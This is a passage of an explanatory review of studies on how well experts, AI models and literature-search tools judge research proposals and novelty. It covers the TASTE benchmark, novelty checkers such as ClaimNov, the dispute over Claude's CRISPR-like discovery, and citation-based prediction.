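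Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored with strong confidence, even if the proposals were written for different questions. They kept the 166 pairs with scores at least two points apart. One proposal appeared in 40 of these pairs, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with 77% of these labels. For many pairs of proposals, nobody in another discussion pair had scored both, so they drew a score for each proposal from the researchers who had not discussed it with the labeller and checked which was higher. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. Leaving out the four most frequent proposals lowers the 77% estimate to about 70%, on 52 pairs.

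These figures cover pairs where one expert was confident and saw a large difference. Most of the proposals were much closer in quality. Of the 1,071 overall scores the researchers gave, 72% were 2 or 3, partly because a model had already removed the proposals it could recognise as weak. As with the ICLR papers, experts agree less when the work is more alike. A developer could therefore use this procedure to collect labels that separate good proposals from bad ones, but it would yield few labels for the close decisions that remain after an AI system has discarded its worst ideas.

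### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and classified each of the 129 disagreements in them by its main cause. The table groups these causes by the kind of help that might remove them.

| Help that might remove the disagreement | Cause | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation, clearer instructions or a literature search | One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
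| | Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| | It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| | One did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Better forecasts | They had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work | 23% |
| Neither | They weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently | 21% |
| Unknown | Other causes | 19% |

Factual help could address the causes in the first group, which make up 37% of disagreements. The researchers disagreed on 47% of comparisons before discussion, so if help removed every disagreement in the first group, agreement would rise by about 17 points, to roughly 70%. If the researchers still disagreed on half of those cases for some other reason, agreement would reach only about 62%.

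A discussion partner already provides some of this help, but overall agreement did not rise. Partners may have missed many of the errors, since someone who has spent six minutes on a proposal can also misread it. An AI assistant might catch more misreadings and would probably find more of the earlier papers. Baig and colleagues did not give the researchers an AI assistant, so these possible benefits are only a reason to try one.

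Better forecasts might reduce the 23% of disagreements that came from different expectations. An assistant could report how similar techniques had performed, or run a small trial. Some of these disagreements were about how future AI systems will behave, and an assistant could help less with those. Baig and colleagues recommend asking researchers to judge proposals in their own narrow areas. That advice counts against using non-experts, who would have even less experience to base expectations on.

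Kuhn would have predicted the 21% of disagreements that came from researchers weighing criteria differently. In one discussion, one researcher liked a proposal to check whether attempts to bypass a model's safeguards leave detectable traces, because it was a simple first step. The other thought it was unoriginal and preferred a proposal with more support from earlier research. Each understood the other's reasons, but they still ranked the two proposals in opposite order.

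That discussion also shows how uncertain the percentages are. The researcher who liked the simple proposal had not seen any relevant papers, and the partner cited one, so the disagreement could belong under either earlier work or weights. Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 summarised the transcripts, drew up the categories and chose one main cause for each disagreement, and a person might sort the same transcripts differently.

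### AI models as judges of proposals

An assistant that gives verdicts needs to judge proposals well itself. Baig and colleagues gave 19 models the 92 pairs of proposals and the researchers' instructions, then asked which proposal in each pair a particular researcher had scored higher. Fable 5 did best, with 60% correct. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, although both were among the strongest models at other tasks.

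Even the top score of 60% may be mostly luck. If 19 judges guessed on 92 pairs, the best of them would typically score about 60%. The models averaged 52%, and their scores varied about as much as guesses would. Newer models did not consistently do better. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56%, five points more than Opus 5, released in July 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%. This may be bad luck, or the model may systematically prefer what the researchers disliked, in which case reversing its verdicts could give useful advice.

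Fable 5 improved when it reasoned for longer, which is the best evidence that it was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning setting to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it rated each proposal separately. None of the other models improved in both formats.

When two proposals answered the same question, models tended to prefer the one that answered it more directly, although they were instructed to disregard this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs written for different questions but only 31% of pairs written for the same one. Hiding the question improved five leading models' accuracy on same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain was about three pairs per model. Reversing the order of the proposals also changed some models' judgments, and it shifted the most affected model's stated probability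 by an average of 25 percentage points.

Baig and colleagues asked five models separately which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more feasible and which was newer. The models' judgements of importance correlated closely with their own overall choices (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the researchers' choices (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgements of novelty correlated with the researchers' choices (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with their own overall choices. The models could apparently detect something the researchers valued, but gave it little weight. A human judge might therefore learn more from a model's answer about which proposal is newer than from its overall choice, though 92 pairs are too few to be sure.

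Giving the models more guidance had mixed effects. Fable 5 scored 46% without the researchers' instructions and 60% with them. Adding examples of the researchers' scores and comments raised Kimi K3 from 59% to 66% but lowered Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. The models often used the examples to work out which techniques each researcher liked. In one explanation, a model described a researcher as a cautious scorer who gave low marks to projects that relied on synthetic data. Learning a researcher's preferences may help a model predict that researcher's next score without improving its judgement of research.

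TASTE is limited evidence of what models or people can do. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and a committee deciding how to spend four months of two people's time might take longer. The models could not search the literature or discuss their answers with another judge, whereas the 77% estimate is for researchers who had talked to a partner. On pairs from different questions with a gap of at least two points, confident researchers agreed with others 59% of the time before discussion and 79% after it. The results are best read as showing that the models did worse than researchers who had discussed the proposals. The benchmark is also weak evidence of how other experts would choose, because it used ten researchers from two AI safety organisations, and six of them supplied all the labels.

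A judge could score above 77% without having better taste than the experts have as a group. In the simple model of expert agreement used earlier, experts who agree 77% of the time each pick the consensus choice on 87% of pairs. A judge who always picked the consensus would therefore match 87% of their labels.

In a side experiment, researchers who judged proposals without discussion or confidence ratings could not reliably separate human proposals from AI ones. They preferred reworded human proposals to the model's about half the time, but they also agreed with each other only about half the time, so Baig and colleagues attributed the result mainly to noise. In December 2025, Baig's team entered two AI proposals, which a person had picked from 40, in a real selection round without telling the judges. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last, and the judges recognised neither as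 AI work.

Models predict some other experts' preferences much better. In *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap Google model, compare applications for time on three neutron instruments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, then used the comparisons to rank the applications in each round. The correlation with the human reviewers' ranking was usually around 0.6, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They used each ranking to break ties in the other, which inflates the correlation somewhat. Still, the result suggests that models can predict expert preferences when applications come from many people and vary more in quality than the proposals in TASTE, which a model has already selected.

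The split between designing research and choosing it also appears outside AI safety. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design better studies than those one leading scholar published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. Models can already beat experts when an experiment's result determines the score. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave people and models fixed problems in AI research, and the best model needed less than half as much computing as the best human attempts to reach the same result.

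### Rating an argument instead of a conclusion

Experts may agree more easily when they judge something smaller than a whole proposal. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) tried this in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, with questions in philosophy, AI safety and related subjects that have no answer key and no accepted method for settling them. For example, raters judge how good a particular objection is to a particular defence of utilitarianism, rather than whether utilitarianism is true.

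Raters score each objection from 0 to 1 on several criteria. *Centrality* is how much the point under attack matters to the original argument, *strength* is how successfully the objection attacks that point, and *correctness* is whether the objection's claims are true. Raters also score clarity, irrelevant material and overall quality. When two raters differ widely, they discuss the case, and either may add a revised score.

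One example is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters scored this objection between 0 and 0.05 overall, because the premise only describes what somebody believes. Another critic objects that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, since calling all of Dahlia's beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs as well. The raters scored this objection between 0.95 and 1.

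Claude Opus 4, an older model, rated the bad objection's strength at 0.9. A non-expert might make the same mistake but could understand the correction in a minute. The flaw is in a specific place, as in a proof, even though the larger question about facts and values remains open.

Centrality is the closest of these criteria to importance, but it is easier to judge because the rater can see in the original argument what depends on the disputed point. To judge a proposal's importance, the rater has to know what a whole field depends on. Raters still had some trouble with centrality. Four of them scored an objection to approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like. Their strength scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall scores ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35. They apparently divided the same judgement differently between strength and centrality, and Cooper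 and colleagues advise using only the product of the two.

These examples show that experts can agree closely, but they don't show how often that happens. Cooper supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings in the 2025 version. The dataset has since grown to 1,461 arguments with 2,140 expert ratings, according to Epoch AI, so more than half of the arguments must have only one rating. A model that predicts these ratings well may have learned either to reason about arguments or to reason as Cooper does.

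More capable models generally scored better on the 2025 version, but not on TASTE. One explanation is that judging an objection depends more on logic and less on forecasts and priorities. Another is that models can pick up on style. Most model-written objections are weak, while the long ones the team wrote are almost always strong, and Cooper and colleagues warn that a judge could score well by noticing this pattern.

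*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines the dataset with two other benchmarks into a score meant to measure how well models can help plan for AI risks when experiments cannot show who is right. A high score would be a good reason to try a model as a critic of the reasoning in a proposal, but a weaker reason to trust the model's choice between two well-reasoned proposals.

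### Shared judgement or personal preference

A model that predicts an expert's labels may have learned preferences that experts in the field share, or only that person's own. The difference matters if developers use the labels to train research systems. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) set out to learn personal preferences, and their results also show how much two people's preferences overlap.

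Two doctoral-level researchers each rated 2,000 AI-written ideas, five for each of 400 real requests, by how much they liked them. Three AI models rated the same ideas. Gu and colleagues then trained a separate *reward model* to predict each of the five raters' scores, and tested every reward model on every rater. The table shows how often the reward models put two ideas in the same order as the researcher did.

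| Person whose ratings are predicted | Model trained on researcher 1 | Model trained on researcher 2 | Models trained on AI raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 77% | 75% | 54–67% |
| Researcher 2 | 75% | 80% | 46–62% |

Each researcher's own reward model did best, so their preferences are partly personal. But a model trained on the other researcher's preferences did nearly as well, achieving 93% of the possible gain over guessing (50%) for researcher 1 and 82% for researcher 2. On these ideas, most of what the models learned was common to both researchers.

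The five ideas for each request came from five AI models, ranging from a small one to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two researchers may have agreed because both preferred the stronger models' ideas rather than because they shared a research taste. If so, a reward model could do well by recognising which model had written an idea. All of TASTE's proposals came from one model, so that clue was absent, which may be one reason its researchers agreed so much less. Two people are also too few to show how much preferences vary across a field.

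Reward models trained on AI ratings predicted the two people's judgments poorly, although those trained on Gemini's and Claude Haiku's ratings predicted each other's training raters' judgments 91% of the time. The comparison with people is not quite fair, because only the reward models trained on AI ratings also saw a review of the literature. Still, close agreement among AI judges does not guarantee that researchers would agree with them.

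Gu and colleagues used the reward models to train a small model to produce ideas suited to each person's taste. The two researchers preferred its ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, in 36 of 60 comparisons. Random choices would produce a result at least this high about 8% of the time. Neither researcher compared ideas made for them with ideas made for the other, which would have directly tested whether the training had captured personal taste. Only the AI raters made that comparison, and each preferred the ideas made for it.

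The training also used a second AI judge, which penalised ideas that were unfaithful to the literature, unoriginal, impractical, insignificant or incoherent. When Gu and colleagues removed this judge, an AI rater preferred the full system's ideas in 91% of comparisons. When they removed the learned preferences instead, the figure was 67%. By this measure, the general quality checks contributed more than the learned preferences. Without the checks, a system can learn to produce ideas that score well with the reward model but have little other merit.

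TASTE allows a small test of the same question. On 63 of its pairs, most of the researchers used for comparison agreed with the label, and on 16 most disagreed. A judge who had learned the shared view should match the label on the first group and usually miss it on the second. Fable 5 matched 64% of the first group and 56% (9 of 16) of the second. Sixteen pairs are too few to show which kind of preference it had learned. Also, two researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, so a model could improve its score considerably by learning their habits. Developers who want a model to learn shared judgement would do better to train on one group of researchers and test on another, preferably from a different institution.

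## Literature-search tools and the judgement of novelty

Novelty is the judgement that a tool can most obviously help a reviewer make, because the tool can search for earlier papers. Several teams have built tools that search the literature and then give a verdict on whether an idea is new. The search ought to help non-experts most, because they know the fewest papers. The verdict is harder to trust than the search results, because someone still has to decide whether the differences from earlier work matter.

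### How a novelty checker works

*Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called the Idea Novelty Checker. One idea in the paper's data is software that predicts which of a reviewer's comments will lead to substantial revisions, so that authors can deal with those first. The software's training data would be past comments paired with the edits that followed.

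The checker treats an idea as a combination of four parts. Here the purpose is to help authors set priorities, the mechanism is a program trained on comments and edits, the evaluation is how the developers would test the program, and the field of application is scientific papers.

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, writes search queries based on the idea's keywords and on titles that a similar paper might have. The checker runs these queries on Semantic Scholar, a large database of papers, and also looks there for passages that resemble the idea as a whole.
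2. Another model converts the idea and each paper into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The checker keeps the 100 papers whose numbers are closest to the idea's.
3. GPT-4o ranks those papers by the parts they share with the idea. Papers that match on every part come first, then papers with the same application and purpose. The checker keeps the top ten.
4. GPT-4o compares the idea with the titles and abstracts of the ten papers, guided by 15 examples that experts have labelled.
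5. It answers "novel" or "not novel" and gives reasons that refer to the papers.

The checker's accuracy depends heavily on the ranking in step 3. The full checker correctly judged 52 of 58 ideas known to be unoriginal. When GPT-4o ranked papers by general relevance instead of by parts, the checker got only 8 right, even though the two versions shared about eight of their ten papers on average. Presumably the paper that showed an idea was unoriginal was often one of the other two. Because all 58 ideas were unoriginal, a checker that rejected everything would have scored perfectly, so this test doesn't show how often the checker wrongly rejects a new idea.

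### Where the search ends

After step 3, the tool needs a rule for comparing the idea with the retrieved papers. Shahid and colleagues count an idea as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in purpose, mechanism or evaluation, combines these in a new way, or applies them in a new field. Suppose the closest paper predicts which comments on grant applications will lead to changes. The idea about scientific papers is novel by this rule because its application is different, but a specialist might call it the same idea with one word changed. The rule does not specify how different two applications have to be, and any two ideas differ when described in enough detail.

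The team met this problem when collecting expert labels. The paper's first two authors acted as the experts and first sorted 51 ideas into novel, moderately novel and not novel. Their agreement was moderate (Cohen's kappa = 0.64). They found the line between novel and moderately novel subjective, and they sometimes drew on knowledge of the field that was not in the retrieved papers. For a second round, they dropped the middle category and used only the retrieved papers. Kappa rose only to 0.68, although the question had become easier. They were now judging whether an idea differed from ten given papers, not whether it was new to the field.

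They disagreed on eight ideas in the second round. In four cases, one of them had overlooked a detail in a paper, which an assistant could have pointed out. In two, they saw the same subtle contribution differently, and in the last two they left no explanation.

A later tool, ClaimNov, uses a weighted sum. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, have a language model split a proposal into a few claims about its problem, method, resources or results. Another step rates how fully earlier papers cover each claim, from 0 to 1. The overall score is then

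novelty = 1 − (sum of weight × coverage) ÷ (sum of weights)

A claim about the problem has a weight of 0.4, a result 0.3, a method 0.2 and a resource 0.1. Suppose a proposal applies a familiar method (coverage 1) to a new problem (coverage 0). Its novelty is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67. If the weights for problems and methods were swapped, the same proposal would score 0.33. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the weights reflect assumptions about AI research and would need changing for other fields. A stronger model gives the final verdict after reading the claims and the matching papers, so the verdict does not depend on the score alone, but that model also has to weigh the claims somehow.

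### How well the verdicts match experts'

The Idea Novelty Checker gave the same verdict as the experts on 26 of 32 ideas set aside for testing (81%, kappa = 0.59). Calling every idea novel would have matched the experts on 19. With so few ideas, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 65% to 91%. Shahid and colleagues report 13% higher agreement than the instructions from a rival system, AI Researcher, achieved with the same papers. That figure compares kappas, and the difference amounts to one idea out of 32. The test also favoured the tool, because it included only ideas on which the two experts had agreed, and the same two people had written the labelled examples that guided the tool.

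Adding a literature search does not always improve on a plain language model. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes another tool that compares an idea's problem, method and findings with earlier work. Its scores correlated with experts' ratings of 93 ideas at 0.384, compared with 0.385 for GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model.

A larger study suggests that a tool can agree with reviewers more often than they agree with each other. In *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025) tested a tool on 182 papers submitted to ICLR in 2025. The tool gathers the papers a submission cites, searches for relevant uncited ones, and checks the submission's description of earlier work against the papers themselves. It reached the same conclusion about novelty as a human reviewer 75.3% of the time, while two human reviewers agreed 62.8% of the time.

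This result is surprising under the simple model of expert agreement used earlier. If two reviewers agree 62.8% of the time, each picks the consensus verdict about 75.3% of the time, so a judge who always picked the consensus would match a reviewer on 75.3% of papers, which is exactly what the tool scored. The model is rough because it allows only two verdicts, but a generous test is a more likely explanation for the score than a flawless tool. GPT-4.1 wrote the tool's assessments, condensed the human reviews into reference answers, and then scored the assessments against those answers. The team had also studied the same 182 papers when writing the tool's instructions. Those instructions account for most of its performance, since a plain instruction to assess novelty achieved 25% agreement.

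Another explanation, from Afzal and colleagues, is that the tool discusses several kinds of novelty in every paper, so it can partly agree with reviewers who each care about a different kind. They also looked at why reviewers disagreed. With one paper on protein design, reviewers who knew the field's history recognised an old technique that others thought was new, and a literature search could have shown those others that it was old. With another paper, half the reviewers looked for a new method and half for a new application, so they came to opposite conclusions, and finding earlier papers would not have settled the disagreement. When the tool disagreed with a reviewer, it usually judged the paper more favourably, which is a problem for a rater who relies on it to catch unoriginal work.

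Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, tested how language models judge novelty without making them search for related papers. They extracted 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, keeping only papers whose reviewers gave similar novelty scores. They converted the scores to a scale from 1 (everything already exists) to 5 (highly innovative). Seven language models then rated 277 of the ideas. Each idea came with the titles and abstracts of related papers, about 25 on average.

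The models made most of the arguments that the reviewers had made. GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. Fewer than 1% of its points lacked support in the material. It also made many points that the reviewers had not, which helps explain the high coverage.

Its scores were much worse. Schopf and Färber use macro F1, which measures how correctly a model uses each of the five scores and is 100 for a perfect judge. GPT-5 did best with 17.2, but choosing scores at random would give about 18. No model correctly gave any idea the lowest score. GPT-5's scores were off by 0.93 points on average, which Schopf and Färber find somewhat reassuring, but answering 3 every time would have given an average error of only 0.86.

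The test may partly explain this failure. The reviewers had read whole papers, including the results, and had rated "novelty and significance" together, while the models saw only a summary of the idea and no examples of how reviewers use the scale. Even so, a model that can list the differences between an idea and earlier work evidently cannot be relied on to judge how much those differences matter. A human rater might find the list more useful than the model's score.

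### Old work in new words

Experts can miss an unoriginal idea too, particularly if nobody asks them to look for its source. In an experiment by Si and colleagues, researchers rated AI-written ideas as more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters Is Not Novel*, instead asked 13 experts to search for earlier work resembling 50 AI-written research documents. The experts concluded that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from earlier work, without acknowledging it. People told to look for copying may see too much of it, but Gupta and Pruthi also checked these cases with the original papers' authors.

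Scientific American reports that a researcher named Ananth used ChatGPT to solve a problem in cryptography and was about to post the result online, but then thought, "I've seen this scheme somewhere." Another group had published essentially the same construction earlier that year. Ananth's work still contributed a proof that the construction offered the stronger security that researchers had wanted, so neither "novel" nor "not novel" would have described it well.

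Liu and colleagues tested whether automatic checks catch this kind of reuse. They had a language model rewrite each of 95 recent papers as four new-looking proposals, for example by changing the motivation and the order of the contributions. Each check judged a proposal twice, first against a list of up to 20 papers that included the original, then against the same list without it. A good check should reject the proposal the first time and accept it the second, when nothing on the list anticipates it.

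They also needed ideas that were really new, so they used 400 AI-written ideas, each with at least one contribution that appeared in papers published after March 2026 and none that appeared in the earlier papers. The table shows how often each check rejected the proposals. The first check is a filter designed by Si and colleagues, and most of the others come from systems meant to automate research from start to finish.

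| Check | Disguised papers rejected, original on the list (of 380) | Same proposals rejected, original removed (of 380) | New ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' filter | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 362 | 117 | 39% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 4% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0% |
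| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The filter by Si and colleagues rejected every disguised paper, but it also rejected nearly all of them when the original was absent, so its verdict hardly depended on whether anyone had already done the work. ScholarEval rejected nothing, partly because of the passing score that Liu and colleagues had to choose for it, since it does not normally give a yes or no. CoI-Agent and ClaimNov both did well, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

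These results probably overstate how well the better checks work. Each check searched only a short list, whereas a real search covers millions of papers. The language model that disguised the papers also produced the verdicts, and another model determined which ideas counted as new.

The earlier paper that a tool names is more useful to a human rater than the tool's verdict, because the rater can read the paper and disagree. ClaimNov named the right original for 366 of the 380 disguised papers. It did much worse with partial overlap, which is more common in honest research. Liu and colleagues collected 160 ICLR papers for which a reviewer had said that some earlier paper already contained one of the contributions, and put that earlier paper on a list of 20. ClaimNov ranked it first only 21% of the time, while choosing the paper most similar to the whole proposal found it 37% of the time.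 A rater who receives the wrong paper will find that the proposal differs from it, and may wrongly conclude that the proposal is new.

A tool also has to judge how new a proposal is, because rejecting every proposal that contains something old would reject many new ideas. When Liu and colleagues changed ClaimNov to reject a proposal if earlier work covered any one of its central claims, it rejected 57% of the new ideas.

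### What researchers have measured on people

All these comparisons concern the tools' own verdicts. They don't show whether people judge novelty better with a tool, and user studies often don't measure this either. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which 22 participants gave higher ratings for creativity support to Scideator, a tool that helps researchers combine parts of existing papers into new ideas and check whether the results are novel. Another study asked 18 researchers how useful they found ScholarEval's reports. Neither result shows whether the participants' verdicts on novelty moved closer to those of experts.

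Afzal and colleagues came somewhat nearer by asking three doctoral students to compare pairs of finished assessments, without telling them who or what had written each one. The students preferred the tool's assessment to a human reviewer's in 36% of comparisons and called 41% a tie. But they were judging the quality of the assessments, and did not judge a paper's novelty themselves, first without the tool and then with it. Readers can prefer an assessment because it is detailed and cites many papers, even if its conclusion is wrong. Recchia and colleagues' participants also grew more confident in wrong answers, so readers' satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy here.

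Liu and colleagues' disguised papers would make a better test possible, because the original of each is known. Non-experts could read disguised proposals alongside a fixed library of papers that includes the originals for half of the proposals, and say whether someone had already done the work and, if so, in which paper. A random half of the participants would have a novelty checker. All participants could also rate how large an advance each proposal made over its nearest predecessor, for comparison with a panel of specialists. The evidence from the tools suggests that participants with a checker would find the predecessor more often, but there is much less reason to expect them to rate the advance better.

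### A precedent that nobody had published

Even a perfect literature search cannot find work that exists only in unpublished drafts. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery that its AI model made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 copies of Claude searched a DNA database for 21 hours and found a pattern in bacteria-infecting viruses that resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known gene-editing method.

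Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes a three-part pattern in which an enzyme that writes DNA from an RNA template sits beside a partner gene and a long series of evenly spaced repeats. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but Anthropic says that Claude appears to have been the first to notice the partner gene and the repeats. A claim-by-claim search of the published literature could support describing one part as known and two as apparently new.

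Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes it. In the CNN report *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) quotes him as calling Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work in Copenhagen. Mestre used Claude extensively during his doctorate, and Recul reports that drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems were in a private Claude account. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work and says there is no way to show that it did. He thinks it more plausible that earlier scientific knowledge and human guidance played a larger part in the search than the words "autonomous discovery" imply.

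Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment, but in September it had addressed the main suspicion, telling The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them. The Irish Times reprinted the New York Times report on the dispute as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

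Both accounts could be true. Two groups may have found the same pattern independently, and Anthropic may have announced it first. The finding would then be new to the published record, though not to everyone who studies these enzymes. Outsiders cannot yet compare Mestre's evidence with Anthropic's, and no novelty checker could have shown a non-expert that the Copenhagen work existed. A specialist might have heard about it from a colleague or at a conference, an advantage that a search of published papers does not provide.

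Apart from the dispute over who came first, it is also unclear how much the finding matters. Feng Zhang, one of the scientists who developed CRISPR for gene editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing". Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota pointed out that the results are preliminary and do not demonstrate gene editing. Laboratory tests show that the repeats become active when the virus infects bacteria, but nobody yet knows what the system does.

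## Research ideas judged against later results

Laboratories will probably find out what Claude's enzyme system does, and specialists will then be better able to judge how much the discovery matters. Several teams have used this kind of hindsight to judge research ideas, which have no answer key. Some carry out the ideas and look at the results, some count citations, and some compare proposals with what a field later published. Each of these outcomes reflects a different part of importance.

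### Carrying the ideas out

In the 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues, specialists in language technology rated AI-written ideas as more novel than human ones. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether those ratings would hold once the ideas were carried out. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. An AI agent had written 24 of the ideas and people the other 19. The researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers, which 58 reviewers scored without knowing where the ideas came from.

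| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. Their final averages were also lower, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance.

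The first ratings hardly predicted the second. The correlation between overall scores before and after was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. These figures are very uncertain, and a true correlation of 0.5 for human ideas would still fit the data.

The reviewers' comments suggest why the scores fell. Before the work was done, reviewers often assumed that the method would succeed. Afterwards, nearly all considered the results, and many noticed missing comparisons or heavy computing requirements. One AI idea owed much of its appeal to a planned study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out used an AI model as the judge instead, and a reviewer complained that no people had checked the outputs. Five other AI ideas lost a planned human study in the same way, but leaving out all six did not change the overall finding. Another AI idea called for experiments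 on a dataset that does not exist. An assistant could have told the first reviewers about the dataset in seconds, but it could only have forecast whether the method would work.

Carrying out an idea shows whether competent researchers can make it work within a few months. The later scores for excitement and novelty were still opinions, because they also came from reviewers. The AI ideas' novelty scores fell by a point, although running an experiment does not change what work came before it. Reviewers may have found more earlier work the second time, or disappointing results may have lowered all the scores they gave. All the ideas were about ways of prompting language models and were chosen to fit into three months, so the study could not have included an idea that needed five years.

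### Predicting which of two ideas works better

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used a less subjective standard. They collected pairs of methods that published papers had tested against each other, such as two ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety training. Judges read a description of each method, with the results removed, and predicted which one had won on more of the tests.

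The team asked 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 pairs. The majority vote of the five was right on 22 pairs, or 49%, about what guessing would achieve. An AI system that combined a specially trained GPT-4.1 with a literature search was right on 29, or 64%, though a difference of seven pairs could be luck. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, compared with 69% expected if all five had tossed coins. Picking the best expert on each topic, after seeing the scores, raises the result only to 60%.

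On the full set of 1,585 pairs, the system scored 77%, while GPT-4.1 without the training scored about 52%. Wen and colleagues found that the system was about as accurate when the older idea had won, which suggests that it was not simply picking the newer idea. A judge might do well that way because authors usually report that their own new method wins. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not make the system more likely to pick them. Mathematically complicated ideas that did not work often misled the experts.

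The team also tested the system on 33 unpublished comparisons from the projects that Si's researchers had carried out. It was right on 21 of them (64%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. A judge could also beat 50% by always picking the established method, if most new ideas lose to it.

The team trained the system only on which past ideas had won, so it would give a non-expert a fairly good prediction but no reasons to check. When they trained GPT-4.1 to reason before answering, accuracy fell to 48%. The literature search helped only when it went beyond abstracts. On 600 pairs, untrained GPT-4.1 scored 42% alone, 39% with the abstracts of related papers and 53% with summaries of the full papers.

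*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result, in which small models trained on past leaderboards matched or beat leading ones. In both projects the standard is whether one method outperforms another, which can be determined even when the problem interests nobody.

### Counting citations

Citations come closer to measuring importance, because researchers mostly cite work they have used, extended or argued with. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) paired papers from the same field and period, one with many more citations than the other. A judge sees the titles, abstracts and dates and predicts which paper has more citations. Training on such pairs raised one mid-sized model's accuracy from 70% to 83%. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, scored 82% without this training. The trained model did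 equally well on papers from 2025, which were published after those in its training pairs.

In TastyBench, by contrast, leading models of late 2025 were all poor at ranking papers by how fast they gathered citations. The 38 papers all improved algorithms for the same kind of AI training and had at least 20 citations each, so they were much harder to tell apart. A judge who can tell a widely cited paper from an obscure one may be little help in choosing among several respectable ones.

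The best-known problem with using citations as labels is that a famous author's paper attracts readers whatever its merits. To address this, Tong and colleagues also compared papers linked to the same computer scientist, and papers on closely similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points on these comparisons, so the model had learned more than which authors and broad topics do well. They acknowledge that these controls cannot remove every bias.

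The possibility that the model trained on citations learned what is fashionable is harder to rule out. The model could also predict which of two papers had received more attention online, with 86% accuracy. Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned something general about scientific value. But a model that had learned what is popular would be expected to do the same, and even papers on the same topic can differ in how fashionable their methods are.

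Citations also miss work that is valuable but neglected. A paper that is very important to a field of thirty people cannot collect hundreds of citations, and the categories used for matching are too coarse to correct for that fully. If nobody follows up a good paper, or people recognize its value only after the citations are counted, it can get the same label as a worthless paper. One of the team's examples compares two papers published a week apart in July 2025, and a count taken so soon after publication mostly measures how quickly people noticed them.

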